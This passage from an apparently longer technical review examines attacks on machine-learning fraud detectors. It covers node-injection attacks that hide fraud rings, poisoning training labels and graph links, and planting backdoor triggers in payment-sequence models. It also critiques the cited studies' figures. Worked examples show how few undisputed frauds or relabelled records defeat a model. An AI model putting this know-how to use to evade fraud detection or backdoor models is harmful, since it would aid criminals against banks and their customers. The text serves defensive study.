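| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
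| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 |

The attack transferred well to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on the first two graphs, but these detectors were often weak to begin with. PC-GNN missed more than half the rings' fraud on both graphs before the attack, so the 94.2% on YelpChi is for a detector that few institutions would want to use. These rates also depend on the threshold, and the experiments don't show how the attack changes the trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms.

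GAGA held up better. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the way it groups the new nodes with unlabelled neighbours, which limits their influence. Its near-immunity on YelpChi was also partly due to the attacker's use of a GCN as the surrogate. When the attacker trained a copy of GAGA instead, the target GAGA model missed 37.7%.

For the other two detectors on YelpChi, the attack was less effective when the attacker knew the architecture. CARE-GNN missed 31.9% and PC-GNN 69.9% with a surrogate of the same type, compared with 55.6% and 94.2% with a GCN surrogate. Perhaps the neighbour selection in these detectors gives MonTi poor gradients to learn from. A bank that tested MonTi only with a surrogate of the same type as its own model could seriously underestimate the risk.

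On the insurance claims, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN missed only two to four percentage points more fraud under attack. Choi and colleagues point to the yes-or-no features, which limit the values an attacker can invent. The attack could also use fewer links, about seven per new node on average, compared with 45 on GossipCop-S and 83 on YelpChi.

A bank that monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed any of these attacks. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN's error rate on nodes outside the ring was 18.7% both before and after the attack.

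### How much of the planning matters?

Choi and colleagues replaced parts of MonTi with simpler alternatives and repeated the attack on GossipCop-S. Full MonTi scored slightly higher in this comparison than in the main results.

| Version of the attack | Missed by CARE-GNN | Missed by GAGA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0% | 21.7% |
| Features copied from random existing nodes | 78.2% | 25.7% |
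| Random links | 79.6% | 39.3% |
| Same number of links for every new node | 87.3% | 42.2% |
| Full MonTi | 88.8% | 43.7% |

The flexible allocation of links, one of MonTi's main claimed advantages, added only about 1.5 points. Much of the damage to CARE-GNN seems to come simply from adding so many nodes, since it still missed over three quarters of the fraud when either the features or the links were random. GAGA was vulnerable mainly to the invented features. Its miss rate rose by only four points when the new nodes copied the features of real nodes.

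This difference matters because MonTi works in feature space, and there may be no real article with the 768 feature values it generates. GAGA's weakness mostly depends on these generated values, but CARE-GNN's doesn't.

The links MonTi adds are also unrealistic. On YelpChi, two reviews are linked if they have the same author, if they give the same product the same star rating, or if they concern the same product in the same month. A spammer who posts a new review therefore links it to every other review of that product that month and can't pick just one of them. MonTi chooses each link separately, so many of its attacks probably couldn't be produced by posting any set of reviews.

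### Does a larger ring gain more?

Choi and colleagues also split the GossipCop-S rings into three size bands.

| Ring members plus direct neighbours | CARE-GNN, before → after | PC-GNN, before → after | GAGA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 48.0% → 58.7% | 54.5% → 61.6% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 58.4% → 86.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 55.0% → 98.7% | 61.4% → 98.2% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

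The bands count a ring's members together with all their direct neighbours, so a few fake articles that many people shared can count as a very large ring. A ring's band therefore depends more on how well connected the ring is than on how many members it has.

Better-connected rings also got a larger budget of new nodes. On this graph, the budget was 5% of the ring's size by this measure, rounded, with a minimum of one and a cap based on the average ring. A ring in the smallest band therefore got one new node, and a ring in the largest got at least 50, so the table mixes the effect of size with the effect of the extra nodes. When Choi and colleagues varied the budget, the miss rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so extra nodes probably explain part of the difference between the bands. Even a single new node raised CARE-GNN's miss rate for small rings by more than ten points.

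The attacks add many nodes and links relative to the size of the rings they hide. On GossipCop-S, an attack used an average of 52 new nodes and 2,356 links to hide a ring of about 12 articles. If the nodes were payment accounts at the $21 each that Tan and colleagues reported, the accounts alone would cost about $1,100. If the links were payments, the ring would also have to make over two thousand of them, many to strangers.

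It is doubtful whether the "rings" on GossipCop-S are rings. Choi and colleagues treat each set of fake articles tweeted by one user as the work of a gang, but that user may simply have believed them. The sets also overlap heavily, with each of the 3,898 fake articles appearing in more than five sets on average. Since the results weight each set by its size, widely shared articles count many times.

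### One kind of link and no defence

All three graphs treat every link alike, although a shared device and a shared postcode give a bank very different information and differ greatly in what they cost a fraudster to fake. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim kept the link types separate and gave each one a price. On YelpChi, 82% of the fraudulent reviews have no link to another review by the same user, so a single new link of that type would be the only information the model gets from that relation about such a review.

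One study tested R-GCN, a GNN with separate weights for each type of link. When faking a same-user link used little of the attacker's budget, the model's ROC AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.043, so it ranked nearly every fraudulent review as less suspicious than nearly every honest one. When each of those links used a large share of the budget, the AUC was still 0.639, even though the attacker had ten times as much to spend. The amounts per link are assumed, not estimated from real fraud, but the results show how much a test can miss if it treats every link as equally hard to fake.

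Choi and colleagues discuss defences, such as adversarial training and checking how a suspicious node's neighbours divide into groups, but they did not test any. They also did not test certificates, which prove that no injection within a stated limit can change a model's answer. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) proposes a detector for injected accounts that trains only on accounts presumed legitimate. One of the attacks it considers resembles the toy ring: a fraudster links to 50 decoys, which are all linked to one another and have slightly altered copies of honest accounts' features.

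### Counting revenue instead of missed fraud

MonTi gives every hidden node the same value, but a ring cares about what it earns. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, measured what fake reviewers achieve for the businesses that pay them. The measure, called practical effect, is the change in a product's estimated revenue after the spammer has posted his reviews and the platform has removed the ones it catches. The estimate uses coefficients from earlier research on Yelp:

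revenue = 1 + 0.035 × (product's average rating − average for all products) + 0.036 × (average rating from elite accounts).

Elite accounts are established reviewers whose opinions carry extra weight. In the experiments, any account with more than ten reviews counted as elite. On YelpChi, the simulated spammer posted 450 five-star reviews of 30 products, using either 100 elite accounts or 450 new accounts with one review each. The platform then removed the 1% of reviews that the detector ranked as most suspicious. A perfect ranking would have removed every fake.

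The new accounts had a practical effect of 0.53 to 0.59, depending on the detector. The elite accounts had an effect of about 4.9 in 18 of the 20 combinations of attack and detector. In the other two, Fraudar, a detector that searches for dense groups, reduced the effect to 1.4 against one attack and 3.1 against another.

Much of this gap comes from the formula, because a new account can't affect the elite average. The gap also looks too large. If the figures are totals for the 30 products, as in the objective that Dou and colleagues optimise, the elite reviews must have raised the average elite rating by about four stars per product. That is hardly possible unless most of the products had no elite reviews before the attack and the calculation counted their missing elite ratings as zero.

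A more robust finding is that catching more fake reviews doesn't necessarily protect the platform. As the share caught rose from zero to 80%, the practical effect of the fake reviews barely fell for most detectors. This was because they removed many reviews that did little harm and missed the influential ones.

Dou and colleagues therefore trained a detector, Nash-Detect, through a game. The spammer mixes five attacks in proportions p, and the platform combines five existing detectors with weights q. The platform looks for

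min over q, max over p, of Σ max( 0, practical effect on product v ).

In each of 50 rounds, the spammer shifts towards the attacks that earned more, and the platform adjusts the weights on its detectors to catch the most damaging reviews it missed. On YelpChi and a larger New York dataset, spam had a smaller average practical effect against the resulting combination than against any single detector or an equal mixture. On a third dataset, Fraudar alone did better, because the test accounts had posted so many reviews that they formed obvious dense groups. The game covers only five attacks, so a spammer using a different one might still get through.

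These results suggest that it would be better to score an injection attack by the money that passes through the accounts it hides, minus the cost of the new accounts. They don't show that MonTi's new nodes would be worthless, because those nodes shield other frauds, whereas the new accounts in Nash-Detect commit the fraud themselves.

### Was MonTi the first, and what has followed?

Choi and colleagues describe their work as the first to study the vulnerability of GNN-based fraud detectors, and the first injection attack on targets organised in groups. Their claim to be first is reasonable for GNNs designed specifically for fraud, but too broad for attacks on graph-based fraud detection in general. Four years earlier, Nash-Detect simulated a spammer who coordinates hundreds of accounts against graph-based detectors, although none of its five detectors was a GNN and its attacks followed hand-written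 rules. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues on fake-news detectors, and fake news is one of the three kinds of fraud they study themselves. They distinguish that attack from their own because its targets were general-purpose GNNs.

Similar attacks have since appeared for social networks. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (July 2025) describes a black-box attack that adds nodes to hide chosen fake accounts from a GNN. *RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) attacks detectors of social media bots. It creates new bots by adding noise to a real user's profile and then removing it with a trained model, which produces a slightly altered copy. Several reinforcement-learning programs, each controlling one type of bot, then choose which target accounts to link to. A program's reward is 1 if the surrogate misclassifies the target and −1 if it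 doesn't. Like MonTi, *RoBCtrl* has several targets and limits the number of new accounts and links, but it bases the new accounts' features on real profiles, which makes the accounts more plausible.

General research on node injection still often concentrates on a single target. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, describes an attack that adds one node to change the prediction for one other node, and learns from a limited number of queries to the real model. This suits a fraudster with one account to protect, but a ring that ran the attack separately for each member would have to add an account for each one instead of sharing added accounts among them.

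## How does corrupted training data change what the model learns?

The fraud rings in the previous section faced a detector that the bank had already trained. Poisoning corrupts the training data, so that training builds a mistake into the model's parameters. The model then makes that mistake on every similar payment, including payments by criminals who had no part in the attack, until the bank retrains it on better data.

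### A problem with two levels

The bank picks whichever parameters fit its data best. The attacker can change only part of the data, so he has to work out how the bank's training will respond. In simplified notation, he chooses a changed training set D′ to

maximise gain(θ*), subject to cost(D, D′) ≤ Δ,

where θ* is the set of parameters that minimises the training loss on D′.

Here D is the original data, and Δ is again the attack budget. In the lower line, the bank trains the model without knowing that anyone has changed its data. The attacker's gain depends only on the trained model, so even a thousand false records achieve nothing if they don't change the model's decisions.

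This is a bilevel problem. It is hard to solve because the attacker would have to train a model on each candidate D′ to measure its exact effect. The attacker also needs a model to train. In *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, Qiu (2022) found no attack that worked without any knowledge of the model or data, and found that most attackers who couldn't see the target model trained a surrogate.

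In availability poisoning, the attacker's gain is the model's average error over all accounts. In targeted poisoning, it is how far the chosen accounts' fraud scores fall, regardless of errors elsewhere. A fraudster normally wants to protect chosen accounts, while an extortionist might prefer general damage.

### Five payments in a million

The effect of corrupted training data is easy to calculate for a decision tree, because training a leaf is mostly counting. A leaf is the end of one path through the tree, such as "payments over 200 euros to a new recipient from an account less than three months old". The tree scores a new payment by the share of fraud among the training payments in the same leaf.

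Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds 20 past payments, 12 of them fraudulent, and the bank flags a payment if its leaf has a fraud rate of 0.5 or more. This leaf's rate is 0.6, so the bank flags payments that fall in it. Now suppose a fraud ring had also made five fraudulent payments of the same pattern before the bank trained the tree, and nobody disputed them. The bank records them as honest, so the leaf holds 12 labelled frauds among 25 payments. The rate falls to 0.48, and the bank no longer flags the pattern. With four extra payments instead of five, the rate would be exactly 0.5 and the bank would still flag it.

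If the bank trains on a million records, those five payments are 0.0005% of the data but 20% of the leaf. The number of payments the ring needs depends on the size of the leaf, not the dataset. If the leaf had held 2,000 payments, 1,200 of them fraudulent, the ring would have needed 401.

Real models are usually harder to poison than this one. New data can change where the tree splits, and in a random forest the ring would have to change the result in many trees. Many fraud models also give each fraud extra weight because fraud is rare. If each fraud in the small leaf counted ten times, the ring would need 113 undisputed payments instead of five.

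Once the bank uses a tree that flags the pattern, it will stop or investigate most further payments of that kind. The ring then has to start with payments the current model accepts and work towards more profitable ones as the bank retrains.

### How misleading examples get in

Undisputed fraud is only one way to change the leaf. The table applies several others to the original 20 payments.

| Route | Contents of the leaf | Fraud rate |
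|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 labelled frauds among 20 payments | 0.60 |
| Five more frauds go undisputed | 12 among 25 | 0.48 |
| Accounts kept for later use make five honest payments | 12 among 25 | 0.48 |
| An insider relabels three frauds as honest | 9 among 20 | 0.45 |
| A tampered data feed drops five fraud records | 7 among 15 | 0.47 |
| Customers falsely dispute three honest payments | 15 among 20 | 0.75 |

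The ring can commit undisputed frauds without access to the bank's systems, but it depends on victims not reporting them. A cardholder may overlook a test purchase of two euros but will probably report a loss of 2,000 euros.

A ring can avoid this problem by opening accounts and using them normally for months before it commits any fraud. From these accounts, the model learns that others like them are honest. Every label is correct when the bank assigns it, so rechecking the labels would find no errors. This approach takes time, and the ring has to pay fees. Once it uses some of the accounts for fraud, correct labels for those payments will begin to undo the effect.

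An insider needs fewer changes than an outsider. Relabelling a fraud as honest both removes a fraud and adds an honest payment, so three relabelled frauds have more effect than five new payments. An analyst who closes alerts could do this one case at a time. Someone who tampers with a data feed, such as a supplier's list of confirmed frauds, could change thousands of records at once.

False disputes raise the fraud rate. They don't change the bank's decisions in this leaf, because it already flags these payments. But in a leaf with 8 frauds among 20 payments, two false disputes would raise the rate from 0.4 to 0.5, and the bank would start flagging honest customers.

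### What does "5% poisoned" mean?

Suppose that instead of adding five well-chosen payments, someone flips 5% of the million labels at random, making 50,000 of them false. On average, 0.6 of the leaf's 12 fraud labels flip to honest and 0.4 of its 8 honest labels flip to fraud, which leaves 11.8 fraud labels out of 20. The leaf's fraud rate falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, so the bank still flags the pattern.

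The percentage of poisoned records is of little use for judging an attack unless the researchers also explain how they chose those records and where they fall among the others. Randomly flipped labels resemble careless labelling, so they poorly represent an attacker who knows which payments he wants to hide.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, randomly flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims and trained a random forest on the result. Recall fell from 88% to 47%, precision from 79% to 38%, and ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.72. The size of these drops is surprising, since a random forest averages many trees and scattered false labels should largely cancel out.

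The explanation may be that the experiment corrupted the test data as well as the training data. Kure and colleagues describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose the test set has 100,000 claims, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and an undamaged model has a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Flipping 5% of the test labels mislabels 100 frauds as honest and 4,900 honest claims as fraudulent. The model still catches 1,672 of the 1,900 correctly labeled frauds, but it flags only about 25 of the 4,900 mislabeled honest claims. Its measured recall drops to 1,697 out of 6,800, or 25%, although the model hasn't changed.

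The reported figures are also inconsistent. The accuracy, recall and false positive rate imply that 20% of claims were fraudulent in the clean test and 45% in the poisoned one, but flipping 5% of all labels would raise the fraudulent share from 20% to only 23%. A 20% share would also give the clean model a precision of 98%, while the reported precision is 79%.

The poisoning rate is uncertain. According to one passage, the researchers flipped 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, but another mentions only fraud labels, which would make the poisoned share of the whole dataset much smaller. The abstract also reports that defences restored 15–20% of accuracy on average, but the results include no test of a defence. The fall from 88% to 47% is therefore not a usable estimate of how much poisoning damages a fraud model.

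### Two months against a simulated bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) ran a more realistic experiment, in which every false label came from a fraud the detector had missed. They describe it as the first work on poisoning in fraud detection. They used 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. The honest transfers were real. Frauds made up about 1% of the total, and most of them were synthetic.

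The simulated attacker has malware on the devices of thirty customers, so he can read their past transfers and send new ones in their names. He controls the number, timing and size of the transfers, but the bank calculates most of the model's features and assigns the labels. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker studies a victim's habits and drafts transfers that resemble them.
2. He scores each draft on a surrogate model. If the surrogate rejects it, he lowers the amount and tries again, or gives up if the amount gets too small.
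3. He sends the accepted drafts. If the bank's detector catches one, the bank protects that victim for the rest of the attack. Transfers that the detector misses enter the training data as legitimate.
4. The bank retrains, and the attacker tries larger or more frequent transfers.

In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only part of his victims' transfer history. In the gray-box setting, he also knows the detector's features and retraining schedule. In the first two settings, he trains a surrogate model on older transfers from the same bank. In the white-box setting, he doesn't need to, because he has an exact copy of the detector, including its training data.

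The table gives the amount stolen over two months, in thousands of euros, when the attacker raised his amounts quickly and the bank retrained every two weeks. Each figure is an average of three simulations.

| Detector | Black-box | White-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 65 | 347 | 4 | 127 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | 63 | 280 | 55 | 210 |
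| XGBoost | 265 | 468 | 0 | 146 |
| Neural network | 273 | 488 | 151 | 375 |
| Logistic regression | 239 | 871 | 36 | 361 |
| Support vector machine | 350 | 1,029 | 31 | 162 |

Without the defence, the detectors eventually protected between 57% and 91% of victims in the black-box setting, but often only after the attacker had taken a good deal of money. In the white-box setting they protected none, because the attacker could first test every transfer on his own copy of the detector.

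Gray-box knowledge made no consistent difference. With the same strategy, it raised the attacker's takings against the random forest from 65,000 to 105,000 euros but lowered them against XGBoost from 265,000 to 190,000. Knowing more can't really have hurt the attacker, so at least some of this variation must come from chance, such as which thirty customers the simulation picked.

The reported poisoning rates work out to roughly 55 to 200 transfers per attack, or 0.01% to 0.04% of the dataset. These percentages look harmless only because the bank has so many other customers.

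### How much of the loss came from poisoning?

The amounts stolen reflect both evasion and poisoning, because the attacker could steal money only through transfers that evaded the current model. The experiment doesn't show how much less he would have taken if the bank had never trained on his transfers.

Earlier frauds can also help later ones without changing the model's parameters. The detectors used features such as the total and average amount a customer had sent over the previous 30 days, and a missed fraud becomes part of that history. If a customer usually sends 100 euros and the attacker gets a transfer of 300 past the detector, a later transfer of 500 looks less unusual, even if the bank hasn't retrained the model.

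Retraining may have played a fairly small part. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, although more frequent retraining should help an attacker who depends on it. The main exception was the neural network in the white-box setting, where weekly retraining raised the attacker's takings to between 729,000 and 914,000 euros, depending on his strategy.

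The size of the forest's trees also matters. They were at most five levels deep, so each had no more than 32 leaves. With roughly 305,000 transfers in the initial training set, that is an average of at least 9,500 per leaf, so a few dozen false labels could change the result only in an unusually small leaf. However, the bank gave a new transfer about 2.7 times as much weight as one from six months earlier, which favours an attacker whose examples are all recent.

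A tester could measure the effect directly by running the attack against three models: one that the bank never retrains, one that it retrains with the false labels, and one that it retrains with correct labels. Customer histories should update the same way in each run.

The simulation probably overstates the losses because it protects victims only when the detector catches a fraud, and customers never complain. In the worst case, thirty people lost an average of 34,000 euros each over two months without any of them calling the bank. Real complaints would stop some of the thefts and correct the labels before the next retraining. The attacker also benefited from a surrogate model trained on the same bank's data.

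In another respect, the simulation puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the detectors used low alert thresholds. They flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, and only 12% to 21% of their alerts were for real fraud. A bank that could not handle so many false alarms would set a higher threshold and miss more of the attacker's transfers.

### A defence that works mostly at the first step

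Paladini and colleagues' defence trains the detector on imitation attacks. It takes random honest transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces details that an attacker would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It then selects the altered transfers that the current model accepts, labels them as fraud and retrains the model. The idea is that an attacker can copy how much a customer spends and when, but the money still has to go to the attacker's account.

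The defence reduced the amount stolen in every case in the table, and XGBoost stopped the black-box attack completely, but results were inconsistent for the forest with an anomaly detector. When the black-box attacker raised his amounts slowly, the defence increased the amount he stole by 32%. The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and the detectors already raised too many.

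Most of the defence's benefit came from catching the attacker's first transfer to each victim. If that transfer got through, the detector was much less effective against later ones, and the attacker's weekly takings sometimes grew faster than without the defence. The defence therefore works mainly against evasion, but it also reduces poisoning because fraud the bank catches never enters the training data as legitimate.

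Two standard defences brought no consistent improvement. One searched the training data for outliers, but the attacker had designed the transfers to look like the victims' ordinary behaviour. The other was adversarial training of the neural network using small changes along its gradient, but these apparently had little in common with the feature changes that real sequences of transfers produce.

### Poisoning the links with Metattack

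None of Paladini and colleagues' detectors uses links between customers, which an attacker can poison without any false labels.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the best-known method, Metattack, which aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker can see the whole graph, all the node features and the training labels, but knows nothing about the target model, so uses a simplified two-layer GCN as a surrogate. The attacker may add or delete a limited number of edges, but can't isolate any node or noticeably change the typical number of neighbours per node.

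The attack has to estimate how one edge will affect a model that doesn't exist yet. It divides the effect into two parts:

effect of an edge = direct effect on the scores + effect through the trained weights.

Changing an edge affects the model's output directly, even if the weights stay the same, and indirectly, by changing the weights the model learns. To calculate the indirect effect, Metattack trains the surrogate with gradient descent, then works backwards through every training step to find how a slight change in the edge would have altered the weights. The result is called a meta-gradient. Researchers had previously used meta-gradients to choose settings such as a model's learning rate, and Metattack treats the graph as another setting to adjust.

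In the earlier toy example, one edge directly lowered account A's score by 0.11, and the new weights alone lowered it by 0.03. The meta-gradient estimates both kinds of effect but leaves out the further 0.04 that came from their combination, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Metattack partly makes up for this by changing one edge at a time and recalculating the meta-gradient after each change.

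The attacker also has to estimate the damage without knowing the true labels of the unlabelled nodes. He can maximise the error on the labelled nodes and assume that a model with a high training error will also do badly elsewhere. Or he can predict the missing labels with a model of his own and maximise the error measured against those predictions.

Zügner and Günnemann found that small changes to the graph consistently made GCNs perform much worse. Some of the poisoned networks did worse than a simple model that ignored the links. In a bank, a fraud detector poisoned this badly would do worse with the transaction graph than one using only account features.

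The set-up gives the attacker far more power than a real fraudster would have, though, because he can see every customer's connections and edit any of them, including payments between strangers. The experiments were also transductive, meaning that the model was trained on the same graph it scored, so the measured damage combines the edges' direct effect on the scores with the effect of bad weights. A bank that trains on June's graph and scores July's would suffer the direct effect only if the attacker's edges also connected to the accounts it scores in July.

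Later researchers let the attacker add new nodes instead. *NIPA*, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reviews, injects fake nodes into the training graph and uses reinforcement learning to choose their links and labels. A fraud ring can add nodes and links by opening accounts and making payments, but it can't normally choose the labels.

### BinarizedAttack and the protection of chosen accounts

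Many anomaly detectors need no labels. They look for accounts whose connections are unusual compared with everyone else's. An attacker can still poison them, because they learn what is usual from the same graph they search.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, studied this with OddBall, a detector that examines each account together with its direct neighbours. It counts the accounts in this small group, N, and the links among them, E. In most graphs these roughly follow a line,

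ln E = β₀ + β₁ ln N,

with β₁ between 1 and 2. OddBall fits the line to all the accounts and looks for those far from it. An account has far too many links if its neighbours are nearly all connected to each other, and too few if almost none of them are. If the line predicts Ê links, the anomaly score is

(larger of E and Ê ÷ smaller of E and Ê) × ln( |E − Ê| + 1 ).

In a ring of seven accounts that are all linked to each other, N is 7 and E is 21. If β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1.2, the line predicts 10.3 links, and each member's score is 5.0. One member then pays six outsiders who have no links to the ring or to each other. Its group now has 13 accounts and 27 links. The line predicts 21.7 links for a group that size, and that member's score falls to 2.3.

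So far the line has stayed fixed, so the effect is the same kind as in evasion. But OddBall refits the line whenever the graph changes. If changes to edges elsewhere raised β₁ from 1.2 to 1.25, the original member's score would fall from 5.0 to 4.4 without any change to its own links. In a graph with many thousands of accounts, changing a few dozen edges would hardly move the line, so a small attack probably works mostly by changing the protected accounts' own neighbourhoods, even though it formally counts as poisoning.

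BinarizedAttack searches for the edge changes that most reduce the total score of the accounts it protects. The relaxed methods described earlier give each edge a single fractional weight, but BinarizedAttack keeps two values for each pair of accounts: a yes-or-no value for calculating the scores and a fractional value that it adjusts using the gradient. It changes the yes-or-no value only when the fractional one has moved far enough.

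Zhu and colleagues reported that the attack hid target nodes with a limited number of changes, and that graphs altered to mislead OddBall also misled two other detectors. In a 2022 follow-up, *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, they used a simplified GCN to prepare poisoned graphs and used these against several GCN-based detectors, including FdGars, GEM and Player2vec, without access to those models.

Zhu and colleagues model an attacker who tampers with data collection. When the defender queries a data source to find out whether two accounts are linked, the attacker can change the result. This fits a compromised data feed much better than an ordinary fraudster. They argue that attacks on edges are highly realistic because each edge corresponds to a real connection. That holds for a single edge, but whether an attacker can create or remove it depends on who controls the accounts at both ends.

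### Few tests on payment graphs

Poisoning experiments on payment graphs appear to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Most recent work on graph poisoning concerns general methods or other applications. The survey by Zeng and colleagues includes a financial example of false labels in fraud detection, but those labels are corrupted at random, which tests a much weaker attacker than one who chooses targets.

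Research on GNNs in general has moved to stronger attacks. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) studies attackers who flip the labels that will do the most damage, and describes defences designed to stop them as relatively scarce. It measures accuracy against clean test labels, which avoids the likely flaw in the insurance experiment.

Other researchers try to prove that no poisoning within a given budget can change a prediction. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that such proofs remain largely unexplored for graphs. The leading method for images splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. The team found that this method fails on common graph datasets, which have too few labels and links to split. Fraud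 data would probably have the same problem, because confirmed frauds are rare.

False labels can also undermine a defence. Lai (2025), in *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, attacked GraphRfi, a product recommender with its own fraudster detector to reduce the influence of fake users. The attack still succeeded because the detector relied on clean labels, which are hard to obtain. Lai's alternative starts with an estimated probability that each user is fake and revises it during training, instead of treating the labels as certain.

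Lai also attacked detectors that use random walks, which follow links at random to judge how closely accounts are related. Finding the best attack is NP-hard, so no known method can always find it quickly in a large graph, but approximate searches still found effective attacks. When the detector builds its graph from the similarity of accounts' features, changing an account's features also changes its links. Banks that connect accounts by similar devices or behaviour are vulnerable in the same way.

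The existing experiments don't test repeated poisoning of a graph model by an attacker who can act only through his own accounts. Paladini and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains on frauds it missed, but their detectors didn't use a graph. Metattack and BinarizedAttack poison a graph, but all at once, and they let the attacker edit other people's links. Researchers could combine the two approaches using IBM's simulated bank transactions, which have dates and complete labels. They could score one month of payments with a GNN, label the laundering it misses as honest, retrain it and repeat, while restricting the launderer to accounts he controls.

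## Can an attacker plant a hidden trigger in the model?

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger if they control enough of the training data, or the model itself. A model with this kind of backdoor makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when an input contains the trigger. Backdoors are harder to notice than ordinary poisoning because a bank's test data will rarely contain the trigger.

The decision tree from the previous section shows how a hidden trigger differs from ordinary poisoning. One of its leaves held 20 payments, 12 of them fraudulent, so the bank flagged that pattern. Suppose a fraud ring adds 12 undisputed frauds of the same pattern, each from an account that has just bought something from a very rare type of shop. If the tree ignores the shop type, the result is ordinary poisoning. The leaf now has 12 labelled frauds among 32 payments, so the bank stops flagging the pattern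 for everyone and its recall falls. If the tree splits on the shop type, the ring's payments get their own leaf with a labelled fraud rate of zero, while the original leaf stays at 0.60. The bank then catches this kind of fraud as before, except from accounts that have just bought from that type of shop.

### Two objectives at once

The attacker wants the bank to end up with parameters θ that minimise

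Σ loss( f(x; θ), y ) over clean examples + Σ loss( f(x ⊕ t; θ), y* ) over triggered examples,

where x ⊕ t is an example with the trigger t added, and y* is the answer the attacker wants, such as "honest". The first sum keeps ordinary performance high, and the second creates the backdoor. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, write the objective this way for a surrogate model, because their attacker can't see the real one.

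Researchers report clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test cases that get the answer y*. The success rate can overstate the backdoor's effect, because some triggers would also change the answers of a model trained without the poisoned data. A tester can check this by adding the same trigger to that model's inputs.

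In an ordinary table, a trigger can be chosen values in a few columns. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) tests triggers of one to three columns and notes that a trigger using a column's most common value is harder to detect than one using an extreme value. In risk data, a trigger can also be a short sequence of payments or a few accounts linked to the one the attacker wants to protect.

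### A trigger in a payment history

In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues planted triggers in neural networks that read a client's payments as a sequence of merchant types. They used real bank data, but the tasks were predicting whether a client would leave, which of two age groups they belonged to and whether they were married, rather than detecting fraud.

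The basic method takes 10% of the training histories, appends one or two rare merchant types to each and reverses its label. Each trigger produces one prediction, so the attacker chooses the prediction by choosing the trigger.

A second method, weight poisoning, starts from a finished clean model and retrains only the numbers that represent two rare merchant types. Clients who never use those merchants get exactly the same scores as before. The table gives the range across four kinds of network. Even a trigger that did nothing would appear to succeed whenever the clean model was wrong, which was 36% to 45% of the time.

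| Task | Clean accuracy | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the client will leave | 55–64% | 41–67% |
| Client's age group | 58–64% | 48–76% |
| Whether the client is married | 62–63% | 82–86% |

The attack was reliable only for marital status, and the 86% there is doubtful. That figure comes from a plain LSTM whose clean version had an average F1 of 0.133 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.297. Four runs at zero and one at 0.665 would give these figures, so the network probably predicted the same class for every client.

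The third method gives the network three output layers. One detects the trigger, and its result determines whether the bank sees the clean layer's answer or the attacker's. The detector was right about 99% of the time, and the attacker's layer gave the answer the attacker wanted for 95% to almost 100% of triggered histories. The clean models were right for only about 63% of ordinary histories, because a fixed trigger is much easier to learn than the link between spending and marriage. But this method requires the attacker to supply the model, and anyone who reads the model's code could find the extra layers.

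A bank might check a new model by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted model on the same clients. Ermilova and colleagues therefore measured concealment by the share of clients who get the same label from both models and by the rank correlation between the two models' scores.

| Task | Same label, basic method | Same label, three layers | Correlation, basic method | Correlation, three layers |
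|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the client will leave | 62% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Client's age group | 75% | 71% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Whether the client is married | 87% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The three-layer design made a large difference only on the first task. Two clean models trained from different random starts would also disagree on some clients, so a bank would have to measure that disagreement before it could call 81% suspicious.

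An ordinary fraudster could hardly use the basic method, because at a bank with a million clients he would have to corrupt 100,000 histories and their labels. The trigger can also be fragile. On the age data, the LSTM responded only when the trigger came at the end of the history, so one later purchase would disable it.

Triggers made of rare merchant types are also easier to find by trigger search, in which the defender looks for a small change that makes the model give many different clients the same answer. The data on departing clients contain 344 merchant types, so a bank could add each one to a sample of histories and check for a sudden shift in the model's predictions. There are 118,336 ordered pairs to try, and more than 40 million triples. Triggers made of popular merchant types would be harder to find, because the attacker needed four or five popular types on these data but only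 one or two rare ones.

### A trigger made of accounts

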